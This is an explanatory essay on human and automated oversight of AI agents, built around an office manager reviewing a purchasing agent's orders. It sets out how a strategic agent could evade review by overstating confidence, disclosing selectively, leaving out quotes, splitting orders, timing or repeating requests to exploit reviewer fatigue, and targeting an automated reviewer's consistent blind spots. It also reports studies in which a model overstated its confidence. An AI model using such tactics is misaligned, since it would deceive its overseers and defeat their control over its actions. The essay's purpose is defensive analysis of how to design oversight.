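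The test results are good for a cooperative agent. Overman and Bayati trained two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model, one as the agent and one as the human, on a shared reward that penalised both harm and needless questions. In scenarios such as giving guests access to a smart lock, the agent asked the human at 99.4 per cent of the risky steps and 3.9 per cent of the safe ones. No test has yet used real people in the human's role.

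The two games produce different results because the agent has different things to lose in each. In the Confidence Game, an agent that fails loses only future trust. Refunding the user after a failure wouldn't be enough to deter bluffing, since a bluff on a hard task would still earn the fee 15 per cent of the time. Deterring it in a single round would also require a penalty of about 0.018 for each failure, a little under a fifth of the fee. That is a small penalty, but nobody knows how to impose one on software.

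### From prompted incentives to deployed agents

The 56 per cent figure comes from one model that researchers gave a motive to bluff. It doesn't show how many deployed agents have such a motive. The figure also depends on the wording of the prompt, and ranged from 56 to 86 per cent across five versions. The model overstated in all five, so the finding that it does so under such incentives is much firmer than any particular rate.

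Arghal and colleagues also ran a more realistic test, in which the model had to judge its own chances of answering real mathematics questions correctly. It answered each question once normally and once inside the game. The gap between its average confidence and its accuracy grew from about 10 percentage points to 19 in the game, but most of the increase came from worse answers. Accuracy fell by 6 points while confidence rose by 3.5, and the researchers couldn't establish why. The better evidence of distortion is that the model's confidence became less informative. It was 28.5 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones normally, but only 13.9 points higher in the game.

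A deployed agent could acquire the same motive without any prompt, for example if its training rewarded it for finishing tasks without interruption. Lovén and colleagues note that the usual methods of training on human preferences don't score how accurate a model's confidence is, so they don't directly discourage overstated confidence. The earlier finding that ten models all asked less often when acting than when judging the same tasks is consistent with such a motive, but it has other possible explanations.

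The manager can borrow the design of the mathematics test by asking the agent twice how confident it is in the same orders, once with nothing depending on the answer and once when a low figure would send the order to her. If the second set of figures is clearly higher, the escalation rule is probably distorting the reports. If the two sets match, she learns less, because the agent may have recognised the test.

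A safer rule uses the agent's confidence to add reviews but never to remove them. Orders above 500 dollars go to the manager however sure the agent is, and smaller orders go to her if the agent is unsure. The agent then can't avoid a review required by the price rule by overstating its confidence. She can also review a random tenth of the small orders the agent says it is sure about. If the agent overstates its confidence on 20 of those, there is only a 12 per cent chance that she sees none of the 20. Seeing one helps only if she can tell from the request that something is wrong.

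## Approval requests whose content the agent chooses

The office manager can refuse any order above 500 dollars, but she decides from a description the agent wrote, and the agent has seen catalogues that she hasn't. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision.

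In their model, a subordinate looks into several possible projects and recommends one to a superior, who may also look into them herself. If she finds out what each project is worth, she picks the one that suits her best. Otherwise she approves whatever he recommends, because a project she picked blindly would probably be worse. Her average payoff is

$$u_P = EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g_P(E)$$

Here $B$ is the value to her of her best project, and $\alpha$ is the average share of $B$ she gets from his favourite project. She learns the facts with probability $E$, at a cost of $g_P(E)$, and he learns them with probability $e$.

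Suppose the manager has a 10 per cent chance of finding out what the possible orders are worth, and the agent independently has a 90 per cent chance. She then chooses 10 per cent of the orders, the agent in effect chooses 81 per cent, and in the other 9 per cent nobody knows enough to order anything. If the best order is worth 100 dollars to the firm and the agent's favourite is worth 60, the firm gains 58.60 dollars per request on average, before the cost of her time. If she found out half the time, it would gain 77 dollars.

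A manager with too many matters to decide has less time to investigate each, so her subordinates gain real authority. Urgent decisions have the same effect, and an agent that chooses when to ask for approval can leave the manager very little time to investigate.

The purchasing agent could make the manager's review easier, for example by attaching the competing quotes. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate gains from helping his superior investigate only if the share of his benefit that he keeps when she chooses her favourite project is larger than his own chance of knowing the facts. The purchasing agent's chance is 90 per cent, so it would have to keep more than 90 per cent of its benefit. An agent that favours one supplier keeps much less when the manager picks another, so it has a reason to leave the quotes out.

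Approving blindly is sensible in this model because the subordinate's preferred proposal is never bad for the superior. Aghion and Tirole note that if some proposals would harm her, she can refuse to approve anything until he produces verifiable information that rules those out.

### Sixty approvals out of a hundred

An agent that has to disclose information can still choose what to disclose. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses the example of a prosecutor and a judge, but the same numbers work for a purchasing agent and a manager. Suppose the agent wants every order approved, but only 30 of every 100 are good for the firm. The manager approves an order if she thinks it is at least 50 per cent likely to be good.

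If the agent reveals nothing, she refuses all 100 orders. If it reveals everything, she approves the 30 good ones. The agent does best with a check that passes every good order and three-sevenths of the bad ones. Thirty good orders and 30 bad ones then pass. An order that passes is exactly 50 per cent likely to be good, so she approves all 60.

The check might be whether the order costs less than the same goods from one particular rival. Every request would contain a true price comparison.

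The manager in this example knows how the check works and that half the orders passing it are bad, so approving them is no worse for her than refusing them. The model assumes that she approves when she is indifferent. If all her decisions matter equally, she makes the right one 70 times in 100, as often as if she had refused every order unread, so the whole benefit of the information goes to the agent.

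A stricter reviewer does better. If $\mu$ is the share of good orders and $t$ is the belief at which she approves, the agent can get a share of

$$\frac{\mu}{t} = \frac{0.3}{0.5} = 60\%$$

approved, as long as $t$ is above $\mu$. At a threshold of 90 per cent, the figure falls to a third, and only a tenth of the approved orders are bad. But she has to mean it. An order that she thinks is 80 per cent likely to be good must still get a refusal, and the agent has to expect that.

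The 60 per cent also depends on a strong assumption about the agent, called commitment. The agent must choose its check in advance, and the manager must know which check it chose and get the true result even when it is unfavourable. Kamenica and Gentzkow think this is reasonable where, for example, the law makes prosecutors disclose evidence that helps the accused, or where researchers must register a drug trial before it starts. A purchasing agent would come close to commitment if its software always ran the same price check and printed the result. It would be much further from commitment if it wrote each request afresh, because it could try several comparisons and mention only the most flattering.

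An agent without this commitment can't get more requests approved, even though it is freer. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no form of communication can get a rational reviewer who starts from the same 30 per cent to approve more than 60 per cent of requests. That limit doesn't apply to a reviewer who trusts the agent too much.

### Recommendations that cost nothing

Many approval requests are closer to what economists call cheap talk, meaning messages that the sender can send without effort or penalty, whether or not they are true. Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Lecture 4*, notes for an MIT course, that such messages carry no information in equilibrium if the sender always wants a yes. If some sentence made the manager more likely to approve, the agent would put it in every request, and the manager would learn nothing from it. A suspicious manager therefore still thinks each order is 30 per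 cent likely to be good, and she refuses them all.

A manager who expects only honest mistakes reads the same request very differently. Suppose she thinks the agent recommends 95 per cent of good orders and 5 per cent of bad ones. A recommendation then raises her belief from 30 to 89 per cent, so she approves. If the agent recommends all 100 orders, she approves all 100, and 70 of them are bad. (She might eventually wonder why it recommends so many, since she expected about 32.)

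| What the manager has to go on | Orders approved | Bad orders approved | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true quality of each order | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| A check the agent designed in advance | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| The agent's word, which she distrusts | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| The agent's word, which she trusts | 100 | 70 | 30 |

In this example, rejecting every order gives 40 more correct decisions than approving every order, but it also leaves the firm without gloves. That result depends on only 30 per cent of the orders being good. If 90 of the 100 orders were good, approving everything would be right 90 times, and even a suspicious manager would do it.

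In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied a sender who knows a quantity and a receiver who acts on the sender's report. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only which range the quantity falls in, and the report can be more informative when the two sides' interests are closer.

Suppose the workshop needs between 0 and 1,000 dollars of supplies, with every amount equally likely, and the agent wants to spend 100 dollars more than the workshop needs. In the standard version of the model, where each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its preferred amount, the agent can credibly say only whether the need is below or above 300 dollars. The manager then allows 150 dollars if the need is below 300 and 650 if it is above. At a need of exactly 300, the agent would like 400, which is equally far from 150 and 650, so it has no reason to lie. If the agent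 wanted only 20 dollars extra, it could credibly distinguish up to five ranges, but if it wanted 250 or more extra, it could not credibly tell the manager anything useful about the need.

Comparisons are sometimes more believable than recommendations. In an example from Wolitzky's notes, a seller has two goods and earns the same from either, and the buyer will take at most one. The seller can credibly say which is better, since he has no reason to lie, and the buyer's chance of buying something rises from a half to two-thirds. So the manager may learn more by asking "which of these two is better?" than "is this one good?" This would work with an agent that only wants its orders to go through, but not with one that favours a supplier, because that agent cares which option the manager picks.

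### When a blank field gives the agent away

Talk is more useful when the reviewer can check it. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller is allowed to be vague but not to lie. If he says that a box holds at least six apples, buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because if it held seven, he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. Buyers assume the worst that fits his statement, so he does best to tell them everything. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached a similar result for a salesman who withholds information about his product.

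The manager could use this by adding a "cheapest competing quote" field to the request. If the agent leaves it blank, she assumes that a much cheaper quote exists and refuses the request.

Buyers in Grossman's example know that the seller has counted the apples, but a firm may not know whether its agent has found a competing quote. Suppose the agent finds one for only 60 of every 100 orders, and 30 of those quotes are cheaper than the order it wants to place. It reports the other 30, which make its order look good, and leaves the field blank in the remaining 70 requests. The agent has found a cheaper quote in only 43 per cent of the blank requests, and it can always say that it found nothing. The firm can remove this excuse by having its purchasing software fetch a quote for every order and record that the agent received it.

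The facts also have to be verifiable. A diamond seller in Grossman's paper can guarantee the weight of a stone, and the buyer can return it if the weight is wrong. An agent has no money to back a guarantee, so someone has to check its quotes before the payment goes out or make sure the supplier accepts returns. Requiring an attachment isn't enough, because an agent may fabricate one.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, add that the decision-maker must be strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant variables and what the other side wants. If she isn't, competition among several informants is generally not enough unless their interests are sufficiently opposed. A second AI agent that gains only by finding faults in the purchasing agent's orders might be opposed enough, but a copy of the purchasing agent probably wouldn't be.

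Language models make it harder to tell cheap talk from evidence. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) applies these models of communication to people who delegate work to AI. Good work and a defective imitation of it can look equally competent, so the user has to check, which is hardest for those who know least about the subject. A page of careful reasoning about workbenches used to be some evidence that somebody had thought about them, but an agent can produce such a page for any order.

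### The same request, shown four ways

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the content of a request affects real reviewers' decisions. In the study, 80 unpaid volunteers made 960 decisions on requests about email, documents and purchases. Half the requests would have broken a restriction the user had set.

In the paper's main example, a user lets an agent send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, but the agent built it from raw invoice rows. A reviewer can't see the problem in the request, because it arose earlier, when the agent built the file.

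Each volunteer used one of four displays. The first had a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third added the user's original instruction and a full chronological log of what the agent had done. The fourth had the same facts as the third, but combined the relevant steps into one statement of what approval would lead to, with links to the evidence. In the auditor's case, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approving would send it to him. It didn't label this a violation, so the reviewer still had to compare it with the instruction.

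| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Assembled consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The 31-percentage-point drop from the first display to the last is probably too large to be chance, even with only 20 people per display. The effect of the last step is much less certain. After adjustment, assembling the consequences lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the full log, but the 95 per cent interval runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. Hossain and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance and call it exploratory.

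Better displays also led reviewers to refuse more good requests, which matters a lot when bad requests are rare. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests are unsafe and the rates in the table still apply. Moving from the short description to the assembled consequences would stop about 3 more unsafe requests, but reviewers would also refuse about 58 more good ones and spend nearly five more hours deciding. That is worthwhile if an unsafe request can cost 10,000 dollars, and probably not if it can cost 50. (The rates might well be worse in practice, because reviewers who rarely see a bad request tend to pay less attention.)

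A trusted recorder supplies the information in the fourth display. It logs the agent's commands and their effects, and never relies on the agent's own account. When the agent creates a file, the recorder lists everything the agent used to make it. In the study with volunteers, the statements on the screen were always correct. In a separate test without people, the monitoring system detected 107 of 120 violations. Among the violations that depended on earlier steps, it detected 69 of 80 with a complete record and 51 of 80 when parts of the record were missing.

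Suppose the manager has lowered her approval threshold to 300 dollars, and the agent has split the workbench into two orders of 450 dollars each. Both orders reach her, but the agent's descriptions make them look unrelated. A display built from the firm's records could show the technician's request for one workbench next to both orders and their total of 900 dollars. It still wouldn't show her the 600-dollar workbench from another supplier if the agent never looked for it.

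Hossain and colleagues varied which facts reviewers saw, but not how hard the agent tried to persuade them. So the 55 per cent figure for short descriptions may be too low for an agent that writes each description to win approval.

### Faster answers and more confidence

People can like a display that makes them no better at spotting errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that carries out tasks in a web browser and lists its steps as it goes.

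With the existing display, participants found the list long and repetitive and missed small errors that changed the result. In one task, they had to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's price that it couldn't find. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

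The second study compared three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with citations, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39 per cent of the time with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the citations and 65 per cent with the list. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the comparison is rough. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A strategic agent could exploit this by following a process that looks reasonable but leads to the supplier it already favoured.

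For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display around the list and linked each item to the relevant step and screenshot. Participants who correctly spotted an error took 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 on the old display. Overall accuracy hardly changed, rising from 72.9 to 77.1 per cent, or from about 35 to 37 correct decisions out of 48. Confidence rose most where it did the most harm, among participants who accepted a wrong answer, from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7.

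All these estimates are uncertain because the study had 12 participants, and the intervals for speed and accuracy both include zero. Participants could also search the web, which may have narrowed the gap between the displays. Many checked the agent's arithmetic, which is easy to check, but missed mistakes elsewhere.

The new display had another weakness that matters more with a strategic agent. The researchers filled in the list from the agent's own account, so the display showed a green tick even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement. They suspect that these ticks contributed to the misplaced confidence. The office manager could insist that ticks on her screen come only from the purchasing software or the supplier's records. If only the agent says a requirement was met, the box would stay empty, and she could treat that as a reason to refuse.

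## Reviewer attention over many requests

A clear display doesn't help if the reviewer has stopped reading it. Much of the evidence about reviewers' attention comes from coding, because people who supervise coding agents can face dozens or hundreds of requests a day, while the office manager sees a few dozen a month.

### One dangerous command

In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of 1,053 paid professional testers, whom a research vendor had recruited for coding work. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

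With so many testers, chance alone would rarely move the 13.6 per cent by more than about two points, but a different setting might. The testers worked in a test environment, where a wrong answer had no consequences for them, and developers guarding their own projects might be more careful. On the other hand, the command was obvious and the testers knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it argues in the same article for replacing these prompts with its own automated reviewer. It doesn't say whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random. If not, the testers who got through 50 prompts before the swap may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

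In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read plans more closely than prompts. The 97 per cent figure is weak evidence of careless review by itself, because most commands are safe and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. The rejections don't show that people would catch a dangerous plan, because users may reject a plan just to ask for a different one.

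### Why people stop noticing

In vigilance experiments, people watch for a rare signal and tend to catch fewer over time. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that those signals are brief, whereas people screening X-rays can look at each image as long as they like. An approval prompt also waits for an answer, so a reviewer who misses something had time to see it.

Habituation fits permission prompts better, because people pay less attention to a warning each time they see it and the prompts look much alike. Hossain and colleagues cite research in which few people read or understood the permission screens of new apps, and people accepted consent dialogs with little thought when they resembled familiar boilerplate.

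People are also more likely to miss something when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the searches contained one and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. Later experiments found the same effect with mammograms, road hazards and simple letters.

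In signal detection theory, a reviewer can start missing dangerous requests more often for two reasons. The theory assumes that each request gives her an impression of how suspicious it is, and that dangerous requests look more suspicious on average than safe ones, with some overlap. Her sensitivity, the distance between the two averages, may have fallen, so she is worse at telling the two kinds apart. Or her criterion, the level of suspicion at which she refuses, may have risen.

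A change in the criterion alone could explain Wolfe's miss rates. Suppose the averages for safe and dangerous requests are 2.5 standard deviations apart. If the reviewer raises her criterion by about one standard deviation, the share of dangerous requests she misses rises from 7 to 30 per cent, while the share of safe ones she refuses falls from 15 to 2.4 per cent. With 10 dangerous requests in every 1,000, she lets through about two more dangerous requests and avoids about 127 needless refusals. That trade is sensible if the dangerous requests are honest mistakes that cost 90 dollars each, but if an agent is choosing its harmful orders, the few she lets through could be the most expensive.

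*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one shifted a great deal, but their sensitivity showed no reliable change. The shift was larger when people learned after each search whether they had been right, because they kept hearing that there had been nothing to find.

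The effect on purchase requests may be smaller. Caruso and colleagues found signs of publication bias in the studies they reviewed, which involve searching pictures. In some experiments where people sort single items without feedback, they become *more* inclined to see a category as it gets rarer. A manager judging one order at a time may be closer to these sorting experiments than to picture search.

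Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses mainly to drifting attention. The cause affects the remedy, because a break may restore attention but doesn't make bad orders more common. Anthropic's figures can't show whether drifting attention or the rarity of bad requests was the cause, because the company didn't publish how often the testers refused safe commands.

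### Waiting and asking again

An honest mistake can happen at any point in a session, so a reviewer who performs like the average tester would approve it about 86 per cent of the time. A strategic agent can wait until the reviewer has answered 50 prompts, which raises its chance of approval from about 83 per cent to 95 per cent.

Asking again helps it more. If the reviewer refuses a request with probability $r$, a refusal has no consequence and each decision is independent, the chance of at least one approval in $k$ requests is

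$$1 - r^k$$

| Chance that the reviewer refuses | Approved in one request | Within two | Within three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (after 50 prompts) | 95% | 99.8% | 99.99% |
| 17% (early in a session) | 83% | 97% | 99.5% |
| 90% (a much better reviewer) | 10% | 19% | 27% |

If a reviewer's decisions are independent, an agent that asks twice early on does slightly better than one that waits and asks once. Real decisions probably aren't independent, because a reviewer who has just refused something may remember it. Asking twice still beats waiting if the reviewer approves the second request at least 71 per cent of the time. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study has no data on second requests.

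The low starting rate and the agent's ability to retry without penalty therefore matter more than fatigue. If a firm kept its reviewer from tiring at all, the agent's chance of success would fall from 95 per cent to 83 per cent, and the agent could make up the difference by asking again.

Fatigue matters much more when a refusal has consequences. Suppose the manager suspends the agent at the first refusal, and the agent's plan needs ten harmful orders to go through. A reviewer who refuses 17 per cent of harmful orders would approve all ten 16 per cent of the time, while one who refuses 5 per cent would approve all ten 60 per cent of the time.

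### Switching the prompts off

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, including security flaws that had not yet done harm. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do to the user's files. Some reports fall into both groups. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

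Like METR's catalogue of incidents, these reports can't show how often review fails. But in most of these 105 cases, people had stopped asking for warnings rather than overlooked one. One person turned off delete protection so that an agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the permission checks off.

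Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skimmed them and 20.6 per cent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". The survey answers may overstate how careful respondents are, since few of Anthropic's testers refused an obvious danger. But three-quarters of the practitioners said they check more carefully when an agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so reviewers may save some attention for the requests that seem to need it.

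### Rules written in advance

Users could avoid many prompts by deciding beforehand what an agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a 25-dollar lounge pass or reading private messages. One group reviewed every action, another reviewed only the actions that a model passed on to them, and a third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, reading private data, sending and deleting.

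The group with rules blocked the smallest share of overreaching actions, 40 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for the group with the model and 60 per cent for the group that had to review every action. The difference between the rules and model groups was not statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rule-writers had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves during the day. A person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group.

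They also saw fewer prompts than the people who had to approve every action, an average of 11 instead of 18, but they approved 67 per cent of the overreaching actions they saw, compared with 40 per cent. Part of the gap may come from their "never" rules, which removed some requests they would have refused anyway. Still, seeing fewer prompts clearly didn't make them stricter, and they felt just as much in control as the others.

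For private data, 23 of 35 people chose "ask", although "never" would have blocked only overreach. They didn't know this when they wrote the rule, and "ask" is reasonable for an error-prone agent. But under "ask", a strategic agent can choose when to make the request and how to describe it, which "never" would prevent.

Participants in all three groups did far better than Anthropic's testers, possibly because 7 of the 18 actions they reviewed were overreach, while the testers faced only one such command in a long session. But the tasks, people and prompt wording also differed, and no real money was involved.

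### Skills that fade

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents damages the abilities that oversight requires. They build on Bainbridge's "irony of automation" (1983), the idea that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared she is when it fails. An office manager who hasn't compared catalogues for two years may no longer know what a workbench should cost, and rest won't restore that knowledge.

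They also describe a feedback loop. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, and a developer treats their approvals as a sign of success, training rewards the agent for confident, simplified requests.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that somebody has to authorise as they happen. The distinction is fair, but their case for lasting damage is still partly an inference, because much of their evidence concerns people who use AI for their own work, such as writing essays.

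A reviewer can also fail without being tired or out of practice. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in ways that didn't show. When they missed the hidden defects, they were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of a defect but misread it.

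### Fewer and larger decisions

The difference between prompts and plans suggests asking people for approval less often and on larger decisions. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human, and Anthropic and Perplexity call approval fatigue a core vulnerability.

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes on her first 25 requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, to a minimum of 20 per cent. When she reviewed every request, 57 per cent of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 42 per cent when she reviewed only the riskiest 64 per cent of requests. This result depends on the fatigue curve, which Turan assumed rather than measured, and on the reviewer starting out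 perfect. A reviewer who catches only 17 per cent of dangerous actions when fresh has much less to gain from a lighter load.

So the decisions also have to be ones people will think about. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back all of an agent's changes until the user has reviewed them together at the end. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden damage, the agents noticed the damage and undid it themselves. In the other 3, the user could still reject the changes. A strategic agent wouldn't undo harm it had intended, but it couldn't make the changes final without the user's review.

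The firm could similarly hold orders for the manager to review in a weekly list. The manager would then see both halves of the split workbench order together. Urgent orders would need another route, though, and reviewing a list of 50 orders can become as tedious as answering 50 prompts.

### Planted errors

Airports test their screeners by adding fictitious weapons to X-ray images of real bags and telling the screener immediately when she finds one. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea with students searching for letters. Planted targets helped the students find more of the real ones. But when they were looking for both a T and an O, and every planted target was the same letter, they got no better at finding the other letter.

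Other results are mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of several attempts by Wolfe's team to reduce the low-prevalence effect, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also caused more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did no better than having two people screen each patient.

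For the manager, this would mean mixing harmless fake requests with the agent's real ones. Suppose she gets 400 requests a year, of which 2 are bad. Adding 40 fake bad requests raises the share of bad requests she sees from 0.5 to 9.5 per cent, which gives her a reason to keep looking. But if all the fakes contain wrong quantities, she'll get better at spotting wrong quantities, while a strategic agent will probably misbehave in some other way.

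Planted errors give a more dependable measurement. If she catches 30 of the 40, the firm can estimate that she catches between 60 and 86 per cent of errors like those. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed tests to trigger a break, a change of duties or retraining, but warn that this monitoring is also workplace surveillance.

### Making a refusal count

The firm could stop the agent from retrying without consequence by having its purchasing software lock a staff request once the manager has refused an order for it. If the agent tries again, the software sends the new order to a colleague of the manager, along with the first refusal. Suppose the manager refuses 17 per cent of harmful orders and the colleague, who now has a reason to be suspicious, refuses 80 per cent of those he sees. The agent's chance of success falls from 97 per cent to 86 per cent. Almost all of the remaining successes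 are orders that the manager approved the first time.

Harsher consequences for blocked actions would hurt honest agents. In an internal test, Anthropic's automated reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions. If every block ended the session, and blocks were independent, only about 13 per cent of sessions with 500 safe actions would finish. Claude therefore gets a reason for each refusal and a chance to try a safer approach, although the reasons could also help a strategic agent get past the reviewer.

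### A reviewer that doesn't tire

In the August study, Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 per cent, and its block rate stayed flat as sessions got longer. It blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved and allowed 6 that they had stopped, so having both check every command would have raised the total only to 89.6 per cent.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated reviewer. This comparison is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm. In a test Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts to hijack its agents with planted instructions succeeded. The programmer Simon Willison agreed that the automated reviewer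 is better than constant prompts, but noted that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands still got past it. He also asked for more independent confirmation of the hijacking claims.

A reviewer that never tires can still miss the same kinds of harmful request every time. If it always misses the same 11 per cent, an agent that has identified one of those requests can get it approved ten times in a row, whereas it would have practically no chance of doing so if the reviewer missed 11 per cent at random.

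The gaps seem to follow a pattern. In an earlier test on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far, the automated reviewer missed 17 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) tested three AI reviewers on changes to the files that instruct coding agents. The best one reproduced 3.9 per cent of the 1,912 concerns that human reviewers had raised. The AI reviewers concentrated on formatting and broken references, while people were much better at noticing missing, untrue or unnecessary content.

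This doesn't contradict the August study, which used clearly dangerous commands. In the firm, an automated reviewer would probably stop an order for $1,800 of gloves, but it might approve a second workbench without checking whether anybody needed it.

Developers can close the gaps they find. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, attacked Anthropic's reviewer with synthetic cases. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen. It also helps that Claude Code hands the decision to a human after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If each attempt had an independent 11 per cent chance of passing, an agent would succeed within three attempts 30 per cent of the time and within twenty 90 per cent of the time. Its chances would be much lower if every attempt ran into the same rule. After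 so many blocks, the human may also be more alert than the testers were.

Automated review can also leave people with too much to read. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that automated monitors of Anthropic's internal agents flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and that staff read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Software filters and summarises the flagged transcripts first, so a person is unlikely to see anything the filter wrongly dismisses.

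## Records and audits that do not pass through the agent

Even an alert reviewer can't catch a problem if the evidence she sees leaves it out. In the office manager's firm, most of that evidence comes from the agent. To find evidence she can rely on, she can ask whether the agent could change each record by choosing different words or actions.

This test should rule out evidence that the agent could change while the facts stay the same. Taken literally, it would also rule out almost every record, because the agent changes the bank statement each time it pays a supplier. But the statement is still accurate, since the payment changed the facts too.

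| Evidence | Could the agent change it while the facts stay the same? | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's summary | Yes | Where to start looking |
| A log the agent writes | Yes | Where to start looking |
| A log that other software records | No, if the agent can't edit it | Which commands ran |
| The agent's stated reasoning | Yes | A possible motive |
| A receipt the agent forwards | Yes | Little until someone asks the seller |
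| A receipt the seller sends to the firm | Only with the seller's help | What the seller billed |
| A statement the bank sends to the firm | No | Who received how much, and when |
| A count of the goods | No, if the agent doesn't choose who counts | What arrived |

A log the agent writes is easy to confuse with one the firm's software keeps. If the agent writes "compared five suppliers" in its notes, that is only a claim. If the software records every page the agent opens, the manager can check whether it opened five suppliers' pages. Software logs have held up fairly well so far, since METR found no agent among its 44 incidents that had effectively erased evidence from its logs. But they show only actions, so an agent could open five pages and ignore four of them without the log showing it.

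The agent's stated reasoning might fill that gap. However, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that stated reasoning is becoming less useful because models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning.

The agent's report describes the split workbench purchase as two unrelated purchases. The bank statement shows two payments of 450 dollars to one supplier, and the workshop contains only one workbench, so checking both exposes the split. Neither check reveals the 600-dollar alternative, so the manager has to get that price from someone other than the agent.

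### Wages and self-reported income

Tax authorities have good data on how much evasion depends on who reports the income. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish income-tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. Evasion was close to zero on income that an employer, bank or other third party had also reported, but substantial on income that only the taxpayer reported.

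The following year, the tax authority sent randomly chosen filers from both halves a letter threatening an audit. The letters and the earlier audits both led people to report more of the income that only they could report. Neither changed how much they reported of the income that third parties also reported, where there was little left to correct.

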